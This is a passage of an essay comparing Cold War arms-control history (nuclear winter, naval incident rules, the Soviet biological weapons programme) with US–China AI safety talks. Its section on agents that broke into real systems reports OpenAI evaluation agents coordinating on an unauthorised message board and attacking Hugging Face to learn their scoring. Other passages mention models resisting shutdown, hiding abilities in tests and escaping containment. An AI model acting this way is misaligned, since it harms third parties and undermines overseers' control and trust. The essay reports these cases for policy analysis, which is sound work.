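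Scientists no longer seriously doubt that large amounts of soot would cool the ground. They now disagree mainly about how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise. In recent climate models, soot in the upper atmosphere lasts for years, and in 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. But in 2018 a team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, found that a smaller war between India and Pakistan would send little soot into the upper atmosphere.

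### The claim that the KGB invented it

Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected to the United States in 2000, said that the KGB had made up nuclear winter to stop NATO from deploying new missiles in Europe. In a 2008 book by the journalist Pete Earley, he said Soviet officers had spread false research among peace groups and scientists, and he named the journal *Ambio* as one of their targets.

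The published record shows the science moving in the other direction, from the United States to the Soviet Union. Sagan traced his group's interest to dust on Mars. In his *Parade* article *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) recalled that Pollack and Toon had applied the same methods to volcanoes and correctly calculated the slight cooling after large eruptions. They then joined Turco, who had studied nuclear weapons for years. The group published a summary of its first findings in November 1982. Aleksandrov had obtained the group's work by April 1983 and began presenting his own in August. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov's paper in a Russian journal has a submission date of 21 September 1983.

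Goure's evidence is useful here because he was looking for Soviet manipulation. In *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (1985), he concluded that Moscow saw the idea mainly as a chance to strengthen Western opposition to American weapons. He noted that no Soviet publication had criticised it, and the following year he found that Soviet writers had kept using the frightening 1983 results after Stenchikov corrected them. But he named Crutzen and Birks and Turco's group as the idea's main sources. Goure used only open publications and his own conversations, so he could have missed a secret operation. Even if a Soviet agent had encouraged *Ambio* to publish something on nuclear war, Crutzen and Birks did the calculation themselves, and other scientists could check it.

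Tretyakov probably confused invention with exploitation, and there is plenty of evidence of exploitation. Aleksandrov disappeared in Madrid in the spring of 1985. Nobody has established what happened to him, and his fate has encouraged darker theories.

### What nuclear winter did to policy

In a 2000 interview, Gorbachev said the Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to him and his colleagues to act. He had good access to the science because his adviser Evgeny Velikhov had been the most prominent Soviet spokesman on the subject. According to an article from the Russian International Affairs Council, many experts think the fear of nuclear winter contributed to changes in nuclear arsenals and strategy.

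It is hard to find a decision that depended on nuclear winter theory. In 1985 Goure saw no effect on Soviet weapons programmes or civil defence, though Gorbachev had only just come to power. If Gorbachev or Reagan had accepted Sagan's threshold for nuclear winter, he should have tried to cut the arsenals to a few hundred warheads. Sagan counted about 18,000 American and Soviet strategic warheads in 1983, and in 1990 he and his colleagues counted about 25,000, with roughly the same total yield. The 1991 treaty on strategic weapons still allowed each country 6,000 under the treaty's counting rules. Gorbachev did propose abolishing nuclear weapons in January 1986, but he also had economic reasons to want fewer of them, and three months later Chernobyl gave him another reason to fear radiation.

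Reagan took the danger seriously too. In February 1985 he told *The New York Times* that a single volcano had once caused a year without a summer, and asked what a whole nuclear war would do. He continued with his plans for missile defence, and the following month the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter strengthened the case for them. Soviet scientists used it to argue for stopping them. Both governments had accepted Sagan's picture of the disaster, and each used it to support the policy it already had.

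### Whether rivals have to fear the same disaster

Nuclear winter suggests a general argument against expecting much from talks on AI. Governments accept limits on a powerful technology only when they fear a disaster they could not escape by winning. They must also fear the same disaster, or they will want different limits. Washington and Moscow both feared nuclear war. Washington and Beijing do not share such a fear of AI, so meetings between their scientists cannot lead to limits until the two governments do.

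The United States and the Soviet Union did not need the idea of nuclear winter to agree on arms control. They signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty 20 years before Turco's paper, and the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention 11 years before it. The Soviet leadership did not even consistently accept that nuclear war would destroy everyone. In March 1954 the Soviet prime minister, Georgi Malenkov, warned that it would mean the end of world civilisation, as Eisenhower had a few months earlier. Khrushchev and his allies made him retreat, and by late April he was saying that only capitalism would perish. After Malenkov fell from power in 1955, the Party's theoretical journal attacked his original statement. Khrushchev's government still signed the test ban eight years later.

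By then both leaders had been through the Cuban missile crisis and clearly shared a fear of nuclear war. That fear was therefore behind every one of these agreements, and the record cannot show whether the governments would have limited their weapons without it. But it was too general to give them a reason to limit one weapon rather than another.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the 1963 test ban treaty and the ABM Treaty for narrower reasons than a shared image of catastrophe. The preamble to the 1963 treaty mentions the contamination of the environment by radioactive fallout, which had already turned up in milk and children's teeth. The Americans also hoped to make it harder for other countries, above all China, to develop nuclear weapons. Some American scientists wanted the ABM Treaty to prevent an arms race, while Soviet leaders may have been giving up a weapon they thought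 would never work. Both governments had to want each measure, but they could want it for different reasons.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement required even less. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, aimed their guns at each other and sometimes collided. Aircraft flew low over the other side's ships, and in 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after passing near an American aircraft carrier. The two navies wanted to keep watching each other without losing ships and crews, or perhaps starting a war that neither government had chosen.

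The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It required captains to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships, and not to shine searchlights on their bridges. The navies had to use agreed signals and give warning of exercises that might endanger ships or aircraft. Officers from both navies met every year to review what had gone wrong. The agreement did not reduce the size of either fleet or keep it out of any part of the ocean. The navies kept it going after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when most other cooperation had stopped.

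The officers' fear that a collision might lead to nuclear war made the problem more urgent, but each navy would have had reason to prevent collisions anyway. Fear of nuclear war matters more for limits on weapons. A government that agrees to signal before an exercise gives up very little, while one that agrees not to build a weapon has to believe that it will be safer without it. A shared fear of accidents can therefore support rules of conduct, but it gives much less support to a limit on AI development.

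### What Washington and Beijing fear

According to the September 2026 report that KPBS carried, the Americans have focused in AI talks on cyber vulnerabilities and possible loss of control, while the Chinese have focused on the stability of their political system and on making their own hardware. The Americans have good reason to worry about cyber vulnerabilities. Before the Beijing summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that two recent models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades.

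China's worry about hardware is largely about the United States. Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) notes that American restrictions have spurred China to develop its own technology. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, sat beside Trump in Shenzhen, and his department had helped draft the latest curbs. Chinese participants in unofficial talks want AI governance kept separate from technology restrictions. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said in Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* that China probably hoped Washington would distinguish between governing AI and containing Chinese technology. In a May essay collected by aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned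 against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange.

Washington also tends to see the danger in terms of its rival. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* treats the renaming of American "safety" institutions as a sign of a real change in policy. In its reading, "safety" implies a vulnerability that both countries share, while "security" implies an advantage for one of them. Both governments fear AI, but they most readily fear AI from the other country. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, lists steps taken on each side in the name of security. The United States has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and considered extra reviews of Chinese models. China's vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor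 in Claude, and Alibaba banned the model from internal use.

China's concern for political stability may bring the two sides closer together. A government that censors its internet has strong reasons to dislike an AI system that nobody can correct or switch off. It might agree with Washington that developers must keep reliable records of what their agents do and be able to stop them. Agreeing on what the agents should be stopped from doing would be much harder, because Beijing might include spreading political criticism.

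### Signs of convergence

Xi personally raised loss of control when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and called for early warning and emergency response systems. But safety was one of four themes, and in the same passage he objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Much of the speech concerned openness, development and help for poorer countries, including 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars. DigiChina's *Forum* describes the conference as a crucial venue for Beijing to promote an alternative model of AI development.

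The president was now giving a warning similar to one that China's ambassador to the United Nations had given in 2023. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the ambassador comparing uncontrolled AI to a "runaway wild horse" and asking for a way to press the stop button. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence and was looking for encouraging statements, so its collection cannot show how often Chinese officials dismiss or ignore the danger.

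Its most specific example comes from TC260, the main Chinese standards body for cybersecurity and AI. In September 2026 TC260 warned that AI's ability to improve itself might take its development beyond what humans can anticipate and control. It also discussed reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities during tests or broke out of containment. Standards officials had already begun work on AI agents. aisafetychina reports in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* that agent safety was one of TC260's six priorities for AI safety standards in 2026, and that Chinese cybersecurity authorities had issued several warnings about the agent software OpenClaw.

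Americans who attend unofficial talks have also noticed a change. Samm Sacks, who took part in several in Shanghai and Beijing over the summer, told NPR she heard "a sense of shared vulnerability and shared precarity created by AI". Jack Shanahan said Chinese participants used to see themselves mainly as the underdog, and that he was now hearing for the first time that AI was too important not to discuss, even without parity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* reports that three Americans who went to China in April to discuss loss of control also concluded that there was a basis for a structured dialogue.

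Unlike most commentators, these people heard the Chinese participants directly. But they chose to attend, want the talks to continue, and met Chinese experts who were willing to talk to Americans. Their accounts are decent evidence that the subject has become easier to discuss, but weak evidence about what the Politburo believes.

There is also a risk of repeating Sagan's mistake about independent confirmation. A Chinese security think tank and Xiao Qian both drew on the International AI Safety Report, and TC260 discussed the AI industry's own reports of misbehaviour. If Chinese experts are repeating what they read in the same few documents as their American colleagues, their agreement adds little evidence that loss of control is likely. Chinese laboratories could add a good deal of evidence by publishing their own tests of whether their models resist shutdown or try to escape. Borrowed beliefs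 may still be good enough for diplomacy if leaders hold them sincerely.

### The agents that broke into real systems

Since July 2026 both countries have had a real event to discuss, which the nuclear winter scientists never had. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be working separately on a cyber evaluation. METR, which investigated their behaviour, reported in August that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company. METR thought they mainly wanted to find out how the evaluation was scoring them, apparently so that they could do better on it.

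Xiao Qian used the incident to argue for cooperation. She noted that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai had reportedly helped contain the agents, and took this as a sign that countries may need each other's help when AI fails unexpectedly. She also repeated her warning about malfunctions that look like attacks, adding that a government in a crisis would have little time or information to tell the difference.

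The attack cannot have caused the official dialogue, because Trump and Xi had agreed to that in May. Xiao had also proposed ways to communicate about incidents before the attack. But the two governments agreed on their incident channel in September, two months after the attack and in the same month as TC260's warning. The attack probably made an existing proposal more attractive. It is harder to tell whether the attack made either government more willing to slow development. American companies' call for a global slowdown that September was poorly received in China.

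The comparison with ships is also imperfect because when American and Soviet destroyers collided, both navies knew at once and both could lose sailors. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an American company and attacked an American-based one, so Beijing had no damage of its own to explain and Washington could have kept quiet. The two governments will have a stronger reason to notify each other when an accident in one country does damage in the other, but by then they may disagree about whether it was one.

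### How far narrower fears could go

Washington and Beijing already share several smaller fears. Analysts in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* named AI that helps people design biological weapons or hack into national infrastructure. According to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), each country also wants to stop the other from using AI against it or letting a rogue system loose, but neither is likely to trust the other to follow any rules.

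Xiao suggests starting with misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. The two governments could name types of critical infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. For malfunctions, she proposes a technical working group that meets regularly to compare testing and reporting methods. She thinks protecting children and helping workers who lose their jobs may be the least sensitive subjects. She is probably right, but agreement on them would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

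One of her suggestions, coordinated responses to AI-generated disinformation, shows how a fear can seem shared when it is not. A fake video of a missile launch would alarm both governments, but a real video of a protest might alarm only one, and an American official would not want to help remove it. Cyberattacks on hospitals are a better subject because both governments can recognise the harm without agreeing about politics.

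For emergencies, she proposes that the responsible agencies begin by naming contact points. The navies did something similar in 1972, but they agreed to much more than a list of telephone numbers. In 1998 the United States and China set up regular talks on military safety at sea, but without detailed rules of conduct like those in the American–Soviet agreement. Three years later a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days while the governments argued about who was to blame. An AI channel would need agreed thresholds for an alert, and it would also need engineers to meet every year to review the previous year's cases, including those in which nobody had called.

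## How the Soviet biological weapons programme escaped scientific contact

The Soviet biological weapons programme gave foreigners almost nothing to discuss, unlike a collision between American and Soviet ships, which both crews had seen. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme after Moscow had signed a treaty banning such weapons, and some of the country's most eminent scientists promoted it. When American scientists asked about an anthrax outbreak near one of its laboratories, Soviet doctors told them a false story, which several leading Americans found plausible. The episode is a difficult case for people who hope that trust between scientists can make agreements safer.

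### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and Britain proposed an international ban. The Soviet Union opposed the ban until 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. But *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a testimony to Congress, states that the two governments had removed the British draft's provisions for on-site verification and its ban on research. The United States was giving up the weapons anyway and thought they had little military use, so it had little reason to let the treaty fail over inspections.

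Inspectors would have struggled to identify violations in any case. The convention lets countries keep dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes, and a laboratory that develops an anthrax vaccine needs live anthrax. An inspector who found a flask of it would still have had to work out what it was for. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

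### An industry as cover

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928. Around the time it signed the convention, it began a much larger programme that used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more suitable for war than natural strains. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly reported to a directorate of the General Staff. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), a secret edict of 1971 ordered its creation. The country already had a large industry making medicines and dietary supplements with microbes, so a new factory full of fermentation tanks did not look suspicious.

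The programme's leading scientific advocate was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who became a full member of the Academy of Sciences at about 36 and advised the Politburo. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who later defected, said that Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 urging it to apply the new biology to weapons. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum but had heard about it from friends in the Academy.

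Several former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the programme, that Ovchinnikov had little personal interest in weapons and wanted political influence and money to distribute. Soviet biology had also fallen far behind the West, partly because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten drugs but that one weapon would get full support, though Zilinskas allows that the remark may be apocryphal. If the general account is right, Ovchinnikov had the expertise and access that Peter Haas thought experts needed to change a government's policy, and he used them to promote an illegal weapons programme.

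Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in Biopreparat and three ministries, as well as a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if war with the United States seemed likely. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the joint history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, gives a total of 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff.

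Many details remain uncertain because the documents behind the original decision are still secret, and even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know the military's plans. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, wrote that the military had prepared to load intercontinental missiles with anthrax and plague. Leitenberg found no evidence of such a warhead. The bombers that would have carried the weapons could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States, so he thinks the targets would have been in Europe and China.

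Historians also disagree about whether American deception contributed to the Soviet programme. After 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes the joint history's suggestion that such stories may have led to the "massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. In testimony two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and weapons scientists that the stories had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, since a government that had already decided to cheat might still have made more anthrax because it thought its rival had a secret programme too.

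### The story of the tainted meat

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals. Reports began to reach the West that October. American analysts went back to their satellite images and found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city. They concluded that anthrax spores had escaped into the air. The Soviet government said the victims had eaten infected meat.

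The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, to examine the evidence. His long campaign against biological weapons had helped bring about the policy review that led to Nixon's decision. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) explains that he distrusted the intelligence because it came mostly from second-hand reports by Soviet doctors. He also had reason to distrust the accusers. The Reagan administration claimed that Soviet allies in South-East Asia were using a poison known as "yellow rain", but Meselson helped show that the samples were bee droppings.

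In the summer of 1986 Martin Kaplan, the secretary-general of Pugwash, passed on Meselson's request for information to a Soviet ambassador. Within weeks Meselson was in Moscow meeting four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak. The most senior was Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister. He had earlier been a deputy head of the Soviet biological defence programme, according to Zilinskas.

*Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) records the Soviet account of the outbreak. After a wet summer left farmers short of fodder, the authorities sold them a feed supplement made from slaughterhouse waste. A plant at Aramil, south-east of the city, had failed to sterilise a 29-ton lot properly. Animals that ate it caught anthrax, and their owners sold the meat illegally. By this account, 96 people fell ill and 64 died, all from intestinal anthrax.

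The story was persuasive because parts of it were true. Anthrax was common among animals in the region, livestock had died that spring, and the doctors had treated the patients. But the details did not always match. According to the memorandum, no two cases occurred in the same household, which is odd if families were eating infected meat together. In October Vladimir Nikiforov, one of the four doctors, told another group of Americans that perhaps ten families had had more than one case.

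That group, from the US National Academy of Sciences, met Soviet scientists at Ovchinnikov's institute while Ovchinnikov was away. The institute's later director has said it was one of five Academy institutes chosen to carry out the government's secret decrees on biology, which he described as work on biosecurity. In a memorandum of 12 October 1986, the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote that nearly all the Soviet scientists present had little background in the subject. They were most interested in joint research. The defence ministry's representative did not speak.

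Nikiforov and a colleague left Lederberg in "very little doubt" that they had treated an epidemic of intestinal anthrax. Lederberg thought it would be "extremely imprudent" for the US government to keep citing the outbreak as evidence that the Soviet Union had violated the convention.

Soviet doctors repeated the account to American scientists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge in April 1988. Meselson called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, though he still wanted a thorough investigation. That September, the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988) described the evidence for the American accusations as "largely discredited". In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

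Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in Sverdlovsk, recalled in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought* that he and his colleagues had considered the meat story "utter nonsense" from the start. They still spent months seizing and testing meat, and KGB agents took medical records from his office.

### The map of the victims

Meselson finally reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. The hospital records were missing, so he, Guillemin and colleagues used a government compensation list, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with families. They worked out where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April 1979 (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994).

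Sixty of the 66 patients were mapped to a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended classes for military reservists inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day and seldom did so again that month. Sheep and cattle also died in six villages farther along the same line, the most distant about 50 kilometres from the compound.

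The map left little doubt that the spores had come from the military site. The study also found that people could fall ill weeks after breathing in the spores. American intelligence agencies had wrongly blamed infected meat for the later deaths because they thought inhaled anthrax killed within days.

It could not show whether the laboratory had been breaking the convention, because that depended partly on how much anthrax had escaped. About 2 per cent of the workers in a ceramics workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind had died. If people vary greatly in their susceptibility, as one large experiment on monkeys suggested, a dose of nine spores could kill 2 per cent of them, and the release would have been about four billion spores, weighing a few milligrams. If everyone is equally susceptible and 45,000 spores kill half of those who inhale them, a dose of about 1,300 would kill 2 per cent, and the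 release would have been about 150 times larger, but still less than a gram.

Defensive research, which the convention allows, could conceivably release that much. The Pentagon's intelligence agency had estimated up to 10 kilograms, which would point to weapons production. William Patrick, a veteran of the American programme, said he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figure. Alibek said the compound produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and people from the Soviet programme later blamed the accident on maintenance staff who had failed to replace a filter. Their testimony fits what we now know of the programme, but no one could have learned these details from the map or the wind records.

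### Defectors and visitors

Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, did more to expose the programme than any scientific meeting did. The Federation of American Scientists says he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Zilinskas dates his defection to March, and Leitenberg dates it to late October.

In March 1990 the two governments privately asked Moscow to shut the programme down. Their leaders, ministers and ambassadors raised it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev, who had let American seismologists work near his main nuclear test site, repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

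American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Their hosts said the work was defensive, but the visitors saw equipment that was hard to explain as defensive, including a chamber for testing how explosions spread microbes. In December a Soviet team toured former American weapons sites. Alibek, who was on the team, later wrote that the trip convinced him the United States no longer had a programme.

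Not every visitor reacted this way. Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet health minister, toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. Finding a building empty does not rule out that the work has moved elsewhere.

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had existed, and in September Russia agreed to let American and British experts into its military laboratories. Talks on arranging the visits ended without success in 1996. Western aid opened the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, but in 2014 Leitenberg reported that the three main military laboratories were still closed.

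### What contact could and could not do

Seismologists could measure a Soviet nuclear test from another continent, regardless of what their Soviet colleagues were ordered to say. A biological laboratory produces no comparable signal unless something goes wrong, and even then the evidence may be local. An American exchange scientist in Sverdlovsk during the 1979 anthrax outbreak noticed nothing unusual.

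The programme was also more secret than Soviet nuclear weapons work, so most Soviet scientists who attended meetings could honestly deny any knowledge of it. Olga Yampolskaya, one of the doctors who briefed Meselson, said she had not known until that meeting that the epidemic had any political significance.

Defenders can reply that nobody meant the contacts to replace inspection. Lederberg wrote that the main question was the purpose of the military site, that other channels would have to settle it, and that the United States should ask for some form of inspection. Meselson kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk. His relationship with Yampolskaya, which had helped spread the false account, later helped correct it. When he finally went, she joined his team and became one of his co-authors.

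This is a good defence of continuing to talk, but Yeltsin had privately admitted the truth to President Bush four months before Meselson arrived, so the field study confirmed what had already been disclosed. The study was still valuable because Russian officials soon went back to denying it, and anyone can check the map. The defence does not excuse the earlier endorsements. Meselson and Lederberg knew that they had not seen the site or the full records, and they could have reported what the doctors told them without endorsing it.

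### Laboratories and test sites in AI

Training a very large model is the part of AI development most like a nuclear test site. It takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment. AI agents that attack computers abroad may also leave traces that the victims can examine without anyone's permission. But a data centre's power use shows only that its computers are busy, so it is weaker evidence than a seismogram, which can show that a country has exploded a bomb.

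Much of the work on a model after its initial training is more like work in a biological laboratory. A small team can remove a model's safeguards or train it further for cyberattacks, using far fewer chips than the original training required. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen are as ambiguous as a vaccine laboratory's stock of anthrax, because people trying to build a weapon could also learn from them. Research on more efficient training methods may leave no sign outside the company. A finished model fits on a few drives, so it is easier to hide than Biopreparat's work, which needed fermentation tanks, test animals and an island test site.

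Governments also cannot count on a large AI programme being too big to hide, since the Soviet Union kept tens of thousands of people working on biological weapons while its ministers denied it. AI researchers in the United States change employers and talk to journalists far more freely than Soviet microbiologists could, so a secret of that size is harder to keep there, though it may be easier to keep in China. In either country, a scientist at an unofficial meeting can accurately describe his laboratory's work without knowing what the military has done with a copy of the laboratory's model. Foreign colleagues therefore need to ask how he would know if he assures them that no secret programme exists.

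## Company researchers and state weapons scientists as participants

Many of the scientists who went to Pugwash understood nuclear weapons because they had helped make them. William Penney, one of the two Britons whom Khrushchev credited with the black boxes, had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb. Lev Artsimovich had worked on separating uranium for the Soviet bomb. Others, such as Jerome Wiesner, advised nuclear-armed governments. Few of them had to consider how their remarks might affect a company's share price.

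Companies profited from the arms race. Western Electric, for example, was the main contractor for the American ABM system. But its only customer for missile defences was the US government, which also decided what the company could reveal about them. Frontier AI companies compete for many customers, and their employees know the newest models best.

### What company researchers can say

A researcher at an American AI company who wants to discuss its next model with people from a rival company and from China faces several obstacles. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies thinking of slowing down together, explains that the company has to protect its trade secrets and comply with export controls, and that its directors have duties to shareholders. Antitrust law makes an actual agreement especially risky, because a court might treat a joint promise to slow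 down as a deal among competitors to restrict output.

Cold War weapons scientists, like AI company researchers, had secrets to keep, and could go to prison for revealing them. But Hans Bethe could explain in public, without describing a warhead, why missile defences would fail. An AI researcher who wants to explain why a model cheats on its tests may have to describe how the company trained it, which competitors want to know. The US and Soviet governments could also choose to release their own secrets, as they did in 1988 when they exchanged the yields of past nuclear tests. To release a company's training methods, the US government would need the company's consent or a law.

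University scientists face fewer of these restrictions but see less of the newest models. Anthropic shared Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing, a scheme to help organisations fix their software before attackers had similar tools. By July 2026 the scheme covered 150 organisations in 15 countries, but none in China, according to Brookings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts that in June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. On its face, the order covered even Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian who chaired the main international report on AI safety.

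Some company researchers also work closely with the state. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, to carry out offensive cyber operations. If the report is right, a Chinese scientist would have reason to be as careful with an Anthropic researcher as with a weapons designer.

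### The Shaikh Group meetings

AI companies joined unofficial talks with China early. In July and October 2023 the Shaikh Group, which mostly mediates in Middle Eastern conflicts, brought people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere to Geneva to meet Chinese experts. The *Financial Times* revealed the meetings on 11 January 2024. The organisers had told the White House and British and Chinese officials about the talks beforehand, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*.

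The Chinese participants in the AI talks came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions, so the heading's term "company researchers" does not describe them. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* notes that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. The two sides discussed spending more on safety research and compared views on proposals before the UN Security Council and at Britain's AI Safety Summit. *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (Cohen, 2024) reports that they also discussed misinformation and threats to social cohesion.

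One participant told the *Financial Times* that nobody could set international standards for AI safety without agreement among the group's members. The Americans' agreement was probably necessary, because their companies would have had to follow the standards. But a Tsinghua professor could not commit ByteDance to anything and might not have known how it tested its models. The imbalance would have been less serious at Pugwash, because the institutes that sent Soviet delegates also did nuclear research.

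Later unofficial meetings included a wider range of people. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported that American and Chinese experts with close government ties met in Thailand in May 2024. In October 2025, industry experts, former officials and academics met in Beijing for a dialogue on the digital economy that also covered AI and semiconductors, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

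### The delegations in Geneva

No company took part in the first official talks, in Geneva in the same month as the Thailand meeting. The American delegates came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese team represented six bodies, including the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), and the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission, according to the White House statement. The foreign ministry's North America department led the team, writes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*

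Some Americans privately complained that the Chinese team was weighted too heavily towards diplomats and general policy officials, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author takes part in unofficial talks. But the two governments also had different goals. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese wanted relief from export controls. China could have told a team made up entirely of engineers to seek the same relief.

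Finding the right Chinese delegates is difficult. Sheehan's account of the bureaucracy suggests that the officials best able to talk to Americans often have little power, and that powerful officials often have little experience of foreigners or little wish to meet them. The internet regulator, for example, runs China's mandatory tests of AI models, and a commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, oversees its work. But the regulator deals mostly with domestic matters and has concentrated on controlling political content. The Soviet scientist Evgeny Velikhov understood the physics, knew the Americans and could talk to Gorbachev. A dialogue with China might need a company engineer, a Tsinghua professor and a regulator to fill the same role.

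Singer wants American officials to rely on AI companies for technical advice while remembering that the companies have their own interests. Tarun Chhabra's career shows how hard that can be. He co-led the American team in Geneva, and by December 2025 he was working for Anthropic. He told senators that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the main controllable factor that could let China catch up (Chhabra, 2025). He may well have believed this in government too, but Chinese officials who had met him as a public servant could now hear him defend the controls on behalf of a company that benefits from them.

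### The employees' letter

American company researchers have become more outspoken. In a 2024 open letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Six withheld their names, The Hill reported.

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They warned that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (6abc, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories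 included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

The letter is good evidence that many people who work with the newest models are worried, but weaker evidence that they can disagree with their employers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By contrast, the Americans who endorsed the black boxes at Pugwash in 1962 spoke only for themselves.

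The signatories acknowledged that no company could afford to slow down alone. If one did, its competitors would take its customers and might still build the dangerous model. Each company may therefore keep going even if all would prefer to slow down together. The Center for American Progress points out that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but neither began a formal pause in response.

### Amodei's essay and Beijing's reply

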